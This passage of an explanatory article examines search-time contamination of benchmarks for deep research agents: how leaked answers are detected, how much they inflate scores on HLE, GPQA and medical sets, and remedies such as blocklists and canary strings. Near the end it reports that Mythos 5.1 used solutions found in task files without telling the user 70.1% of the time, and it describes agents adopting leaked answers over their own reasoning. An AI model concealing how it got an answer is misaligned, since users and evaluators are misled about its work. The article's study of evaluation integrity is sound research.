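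The program flagged about 3.4% of the HLE questions for each agent, 1.0–1.2% of the SimpleQA questions and 1.9–4.2% of the attempts at GPQA. In one case, Sonar Deep Research compared its own answer to an HLE question with the one listed in a copy of the dataset, and chose the listed answer.

This check is rough. For HLE, it counts any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle", including one with the word "athlete". It also misses all copies on other sites. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. The rates therefore reflect Perplexity's search tools more than search agents in general.

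On HLE, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research was over 20 points more accurate. The flagged questions could simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. This is better evidence that the leaks mattered, because both runs used the same questions. The researchers had also picked the questions by the pages retrieved. If they had picked questions answered correctly in the first run, some of those answers could have been lucky, and accuracy could have fallen in the second run even without the block.

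The effect on the total score is small. If the 15% is in percentage points, leaks on 3.4% of the questions add about half a point to an HLE score (0.034 × 15). Han and colleagues note that small differences can still decide rankings on HLE, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by 2.2 points.

Other sites may leak answers too. When the researchers allowed only pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most clearly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Some of the excluded pages may have copied or discussed the questions, but others may have been useful new sources. The date filter also relies on information that some pages lack, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from leaks.

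### Three grades of leakage

A page on Hugging Face may describe a benchmark without showing its answers, and a forum may show the answers without naming the benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore looked at what the agent actually read. They distinguish three grades:

- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include an address that suggests benchmark material. A program compares each address with a list of dataset names, data-hosting sites, and flashcard and exam sites.
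- **Question-context leakage:** a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or its original context, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the page contains both the question and its answer. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, flags a page only if it repeats long stretches of the question word for word and pairs them with the right answer. A similar case with a patient of a different age doesn't count.

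The list for the first grade includes general words such as "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about blood tests could match. The judge for the third grade is much stricter. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, people confirmed about 95% of the leaks it flagged. On 160 questions from another set, Medbullets, it found 83% of the leaks and flagged nothing wrongly, though there were at most about a dozen leaks.

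The main experiments tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open Alibaba agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible, on six medical benchmarks. The "any flag" column gives the share of questions with at least a suspicious address, and the next column gives the share for which the agent opened a page with the answer. The last three columns give accuracy. All figures are in %.

| Benchmark | Questions | Any flag | Answer page | No search | Search, all questions | Search, unflagged questions |
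|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 29.8 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 28.4 | 40.6 | 37.6 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 20.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Answer pages were most common for MedMCQA, whose questions come from Indian medical entrance exams. Wang and colleagues point out that exam-preparation sites, forums and social media have copied such questions for years. But the agent also found answers to a few questions from MedXpertQA and HLE-149, both from 2025.

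Finding the answer usually changed what the agent did next. In one example, it found the listed answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time when it reached an answer page and 79% one step later. The real improvement was smaller, because a step with no answer yet counts as wrong. Some sites also listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent until it noticed.

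Wang and colleagues also used survival analysis, a method for studying how long it takes for an event to happen, to examine how soon the agent first answered correctly. Once the agent had seen an answer page, its chance of reaching the right answer at any given step was 2.2 to 8.9 times as high as before, depending on the benchmark, though the result for Medbullets narrowly missed statistical significance. A suspicious address alone had no such effect, and on five of the six benchmarks the agent was slower to reach the right answer after one appeared.

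### Are contaminated and clean questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on the unflagged ones. The difference measures inflation only if flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard, which the researchers say they assume.

The counts don't support such a large effect. The agent answered 37 of the 149 questions correctly, and the judge found answer pages for only three of them. If the agent had missed all three, its score would have been 34 out of 149, or 22.8%, so the detected leaks can explain at most 2 of the 4 points. The judge may have missed some leaks, but chance could also explain the difference. The agent got 16 of 77 unflagged questions and 21 of 72 flagged ones right, and the gap between those rates is not statistically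 significant.

The same comparison gives the opposite result on MedQA and MedMCQA. The agent scored higher on the unflagged questions than on the full set, which would imply that contamination lowered its scores by 1.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. More likely, the flagged questions were harder. An agent runs more searches on harder questions, and each search is another chance for a suspicious web address to appear in the results.

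Han and colleagues' results on GPQA fit this explanation. Blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the contaminated questions, even though agents were no more accurate on contaminated attempts than on clean ones. The leaked answers had probably been making up for the greater difficulty of the contaminated questions.

MedMCQA has enough answer pages to show how much the assumption matters. The agent found one for 507 questions and answered 481 of these correctly. The estimated inflation depends on how many it would have answered correctly without the leak:

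| Assumed accuracy on the 507 questions without the leak | Extra correct answers | Inflation of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2%, as on unflagged questions | 24 | 1.1 points |
| 84.4%, as on questions with only a suspicious address | 53 | 2.5 points |
| 72.5%, as on all questions without search | 114 | 5.4 points |

Search added 14.9 points to the agent's MedMCQA score, and leaks could account for between less than a tenth and more than a third of that gain. The middle estimate seems the most reasonable because those questions also led the agent to suspicious addresses. Rerunning the 507 questions with the answer pages blocked would measure how much of the gain came from leaks.

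Frequent leakage can also inflate a score very little. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it needed the leaked pages for very few of its answers. Leaked answers could account for the whole two-point gain, so the gain can't be credited to skilful searching. MedQA is a poor test of what search adds for this agent, because the model already knows nearly all the answers and the web supplies many of the rest.

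### When is the source document itself a leak?

Wang and colleagues found no leaks when Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent that seems to search curated sources, answered 100 MedQA questions. When they tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers, they counted most of them as contaminated (65 of 100 in the paper's appendix, 78% in its main text).

But PubMedQA normally gives the model the abstract and asks it to answer from the text, so an agent that finds the abstract has found the document the benchmark's designers meant it to read. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test. The same is true of the second grade of leakage, which includes finding the article a question is based on. In OKBench, for example, the retriever is supposed to find the linked news article.

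Source-linked questions therefore need a rule, set before the test, about what the agent may find:

| What the test is meant to measure | The source document | A page that lists the question and its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading evidence | Intended evidence | Leak |
| Reasoning out an answer | Leak if it states the answer | Leak |
| Predicting a result | Leak if it reports the result | Leak |

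#### Predicting benchmark scores

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score on a benchmark, given only a description of the task and the test's setup. They collected 2,290 descriptions and scores from published papers. If a search returns the paper that reports a score, the model can read the score instead of predicting it.

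The researchers removed dataset names and numerical results from the descriptions. They checked 60 descriptions and found that 59 were properly anonymous and none revealed the score. But when they tried GPT-5's built-in web search, an audit found that about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, since a description that omits a dataset's name can still contain enough detail to find it.

Park and colleagues therefore built their own retriever. It searches an archive of research papers, leaves out the question's source papers, and returns at most two documents per query. A model can search up to four times. With this retriever, GPT-5's predictions missed the true score by 14.0 points on average, compared with 14.7 without search. Qwen3-32B's average error rose slightly with search, from 19.6 points to 20.8.

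Removing the source papers doesn't remove every copy of a result, because later papers often repeat earlier scores in their own tables. A second experiment reduced this risk by having models predict 79 results from newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed those papers. The models could use ordinary web search, but the researchers discarded any prediction for which the model had retrieved the target paper. Search reduced GPT-5's average error from 15.0 to 14.1 points, a reduction similar to the controlled retriever's. This similarity suggests that the small benefit in the first experiment didn't come mainly from leaked scores.

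The gold-document condition makes little sense for such a test. The gold paper states the score, so a model given the paper only needs to copy the number, and the result doesn't measure how well the model can predict. A better upper comparison would give the model related papers that don't report the target result.

### Blocking pages and correcting scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Opus 4.6, describes several safeguards for HLE. A blocklist kept the search and page-opening tools from using certain sites. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript and flagged those in which the agent seemed to have found an answer on a page about HLE. People reviewed the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. An improved version of this check later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

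In March 2026, Anthropic also corrected its scores on BrowseComp after the improved check found what it calls "unintended solutions". Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Model and setup | First score | New cases | What Anthropic did | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 11 | Ran them again; 8 were right | 86.57% |
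| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 11 | Ran them again; 5 were right | 82.07% |

Marking every contaminated answer wrong removes some points that the agents could have earned without the leaks, because they answered 13 of the 22 questions correctly on the second run, when the leaks were blocked. If Anthropic had done this for all 11 of Opus 4.6's cases in the multi-agent setup, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

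Marking the cases wrong takes little work and avoids giving undeserved credit. Running them again gives a better estimate, though one new attempt at a hard question still depends on luck. An evaluator could also drop the affected questions, but this changes the mix of questions, and the medical results show that leaked questions can be harder or easier than the rest.

All these corrections are below one point, but they cover only the cases that the checks found in the runs Anthropic chose to inspect. For the single-agent results, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring setup, so scores for the other setups may still include similar cases. Comparing a corrected score with another developer's uncorrected one slightly favours the developer that checked less.

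Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar procedure for HLE, with Claude Opus 5 reviewing all the transcripts. The agent could open only addresses that had already appeared in its search results or elsewhere in the session, so it couldn't reach a known dataset by guessing its address.

### What the other remedies cost

A blocklist is quick to set up but needs constant upkeep, because anyone can post a copy at a new address. A broader list blocks more copies but also more legitimate pages. If an evaluator blocked every address matching Wang and colleagues' patterns, an agent could lose useful medical pages whose addresses contain the word "test".

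A frozen collection of documents, such as the one in BrowseComp-Plus, stops new copies of the benchmark from appearing during the test. A large web crawl may already contain copies of older benchmarks, but evaluators can search all the frozen documents for the benchmark's questions before they start. However, collecting and checking the evidence takes a lot of work, and the results don't measure how an agent handles the live web.

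Private questions have no public copies for a search to find. Scale AI, which helped to create HLE, describes a held-out set of private questions for measuring how far models have overfitted to the public ones. But outsiders can't check private questions for errors, and an agent reveals parts of them whenever it types them into a search engine. Questions about recent events don't need to be secret at first, but evaluators have to keep replacing them as copies and discussions appear. For testing prediction, the safest question is one whose answer nobody has published yet.

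Some benchmarks include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that helps developers find the dataset and remove it from their training text. A search tool could also reject pages that contain the string. This works only if every copy still contains the string, and Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which it had been removed. Requiring registration to download a dataset fails in a similar way, because a registered user can post an open copy.

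Inspecting the logs can catch leaks that the other methods miss, but it adds to the cost. Wang and colleagues spent $384 running Tongyi Deep Research and $221 on the judge model. Some commercial agents also provide only limited logs. Gemini Deep Research, for example, provided the addresses it visited and summaries of what it found, but not its full search history, so the researchers had to match the questions against the visited pages and check the results by hand.

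An agent's final answer can't replace the log, because models don't reliably disclose that they found a solution. Anthropic reports that in its tests on programming tasks whose files already contained the solution, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Those tasks involved no web search, so the rate may differ for search agents.

Publishing complete logs lets other researchers look for leaks, as Han and colleagues did with theirs. But logs contain the questions and sometimes the answers, and an agent can find a public copy in a later search. Giving reviewers access on request, or removing the questions and answers before publication, reduces this risk but makes independent checks harder.
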